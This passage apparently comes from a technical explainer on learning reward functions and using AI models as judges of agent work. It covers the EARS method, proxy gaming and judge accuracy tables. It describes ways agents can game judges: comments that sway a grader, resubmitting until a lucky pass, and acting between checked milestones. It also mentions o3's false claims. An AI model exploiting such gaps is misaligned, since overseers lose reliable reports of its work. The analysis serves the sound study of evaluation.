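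In the first stage, one model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features, each with a likely range. For rules on pandemic lockdowns, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. In the second stage, EARS generates outcomes by picking a value for each feature, and a model given the description picks the better of two outcomes. EARS then looks for feature weights that agree with these choices.

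Suppose, for example, that a reward subtracts $a$ for each percentage point of people in critical condition and $d$ for each day of lockdown. The model prefers 2% critical with 60 days of lockdown to 4% with 20 days. This means that

$$2a+60d < 4a+20d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a > 20d.$$

It also prefers 3% with 20 days to 2% with 60 days, which gives $a < 40d$. After two answers, we know that one percentage point is worth between 20 and 40 days of lockdown. EARS chooses its next question so that the remaining candidate weights differ as much as possible in the answers they predict. The outcomes in these questions don't have to occur, or even be physically possible.

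To test the method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started with known rewards and had a model describe them in words. They compared how the original reward and the learned one ranked 500 simulated histories. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The table shows the correlations for four of the six objectives, averaged over three runs. "Direct" means a model wrote the reward from the description without making comparisons.

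| Original objective | Ordinary description: direct | Ordinary description: EARS | Very detailed description: direct | Very detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: strict, steady lockdowns | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes: lowest health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes: low treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: highest average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

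In the second row, a model that had seen the original reward's code wrote the very detailed description, but direct prompting still produced a poor reward from it, so missing information was probably not the problem. The models seem to have been better at using a description to compare two outcomes than at writing one formula that ranks all outcomes. Direct prompting did very well when the objective was a single quantity, average speed.

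The remaining two objectives were harder for EARS too. One trades infections against lockdown strictness, and the other trades traffic speed against safe distances between vehicles. Even with the very detailed description, EARS reached only 0.32 and 0.20. With the ordinary description of the traffic trade-off, it did worse than direct prompting, which reached 0.27.

These correlations also don't show how an agent would behave if it optimised the learned reward. The 500 histories came from agents that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had trained on the original reward. An agent trained on an EARS reward might behave quite differently, in ways that the learned reward ranks highly and the original doesn't. The researchers chose the ranking test partly because training agents in these simulations takes a great deal of computing. The test is a good way to compare rewards before optimisation, but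 it doesn't measure the effects of optimisation that Goodhart's law describes.

The features can introduce errors even if the weights are right. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a similar process that people can carry out. Someone lists the goals in a task description, asks why each one matters, and finds a way to measure each underlying goal. For a car journey, "avoid construction" becomes "minimise time", which is measured as the trip's duration in seconds. Comparisons then determine the weights.

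Each of those steps can lose something. A passenger who wanted to avoid construction because of the dust won't benefit from a faster route through it. Shi and Knox also suggest using peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions, but a car can hit a cyclist without accelerating or braking sharply. They acknowledge that agents can game such proxies and recommend using several, chosen so that an agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what people wanted. That is good advice, but choosing such a set requires knowing how an agent might game each proxy.

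### A model as the judge

A model can also judge finished work directly. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on digital tasks for ordinary users. Each task has a *rubric*, a list of criteria (4.3 on average), and a model scores each criterion from 1 to 5 with a short reason. For the strongest agents, 72% of the criteria that lost any marks received a 4. So the judge can record that work is nearly right, which a pass/fail test can't do. But judges probably disagree most about whether a criterion deserves a 4 or a 5.

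For longer work, the judge has to select which parts to check. *OS-Themis* (2026) computes rewards for agents that operate apps through the screen. It selects about seven milestones per task, or 36% of all steps, and judges the attempt from those. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent that deletes a file between milestones might still get a full score.

Defenders of model judges argue that a judge can interpret a request, whereas a test checks only for what its author expected. A judge can accept any sensible fix for the crashing date form, and it can read the code of program B and notice that the program discards second phone numbers. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), agents built a number-guessing game that passed all 43 of its tests and the gate. A further check against the original task description found three gaps. For example, the description barred the game from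 storing anything between runs or using the network, but no test would have failed if it had done either. After further revisions, the game passed 47 tests and the check found no more gaps.

How much to rely on such a judge depends on its accuracy, which varies greatly with the question. Aggarwal and Hu measured their pair of judges on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had identified as overspecified or sound. They also cite results for SPICE, a 2025 tool that uses a model to assess benchmark tasks. The last row of the table covers the models, mentioned earlier, that reviewed programs in BOBA.

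| Question for the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the tests reject reasonable fixes? (Aggarwal and Hu) | Flagged 89% of overspecified tasks and 4% of sound ones |
| Is the task description clear? (SPICE) | Agreed with human annotators on 87.3% of tasks |
| Do the tests cover the task properly? (SPICE) | Agreed with human annotators on 68.5% of tasks |
| Is this finished program correct? (BOBA) | Seven of ten models accepted 77% to 95% of wrong programs |

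The first result is impressive, but the tasks were clear cases, and nobody has measured the judges' accuracy on borderline ones. Comparing a description with some tests is also easier in one respect than judging a program, which requires working out what the code will do. A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite research on defective benchmark tasks which found that counting every flagged task as a detected defect overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points.

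If the error rates are known, researchers can correct an average for them. If a share $p$ of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified is really overspecified, the judges should flag $0.893p + 0.043(1-p)$ of all tasks. They flagged 23.4%, so

$$p = \frac{0.234-0.043}{0.893-0.043} \approx 22.5\%.$$

If the judges are as accurate on the other tasks as on the clear cases, their wrong flags and missed cases nearly cancel out, and they give a good estimate for the whole benchmark. But about 16 of their 117 flags would still be wrong, which matters for an agent whose work is wrongly flagged.

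The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the tasks to mislead the judges. An agent that optimises against a judge changes its work in response to the verdicts, so an error rate measured on ordinary work may no longer apply. In Anthropic's web-page experiment, the judging model's scores generally kept rising even though the engineer regularly preferred a middle version, so the scores didn't show when to stop.

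OpenAI's explanation of o3's false claims suggests that the effect can also persist after training. Part of the problem is that a model used as a judge can be swayed by claims in the work it grades. For example, a code comment saying that the contacts importer keeps every phone number has no effect on a test of the importer, but a model that reads the code may treat the comment as true.

An agent can benefit from a judge's inconsistency even if it never tries to persuade the judge. When Aggarwal and Hu ran the same judges on the same 138 tasks again, 6 of the verdicts changed. If a search loop lets an agent resubmit borderline work until it passes, some of that work will pass by chance. Requiring several favourable verdicts helps only with errors that vary from one verdict to the next.

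Adding a second model doesn't necessarily correct the remaining errors either. On the 206 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones, and requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree reduced this to 4%. But Claude alone was as accurate as the pair, and both models were wrong about the same four sound tasks. The council of judges that Karpathy proposes would therefore need members that make different mistakes, even after an agent has learned to satisfy all of them.

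The method of Yao and colleagues relies less on the judge's opinion because it makes the judge write a test. To check whether program B loses phone numbers, the judge can write a file containing a person with two numbers and run the program on it. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the code's comments are. In a benchmark, the reference solution is then used to confirm that the test's expected answer is correct. A developer building something new has no reference solution, but can check one short test much faster than a whole program. The new test also becomes another visible check, and later versions can pass it while still losing the photographs.
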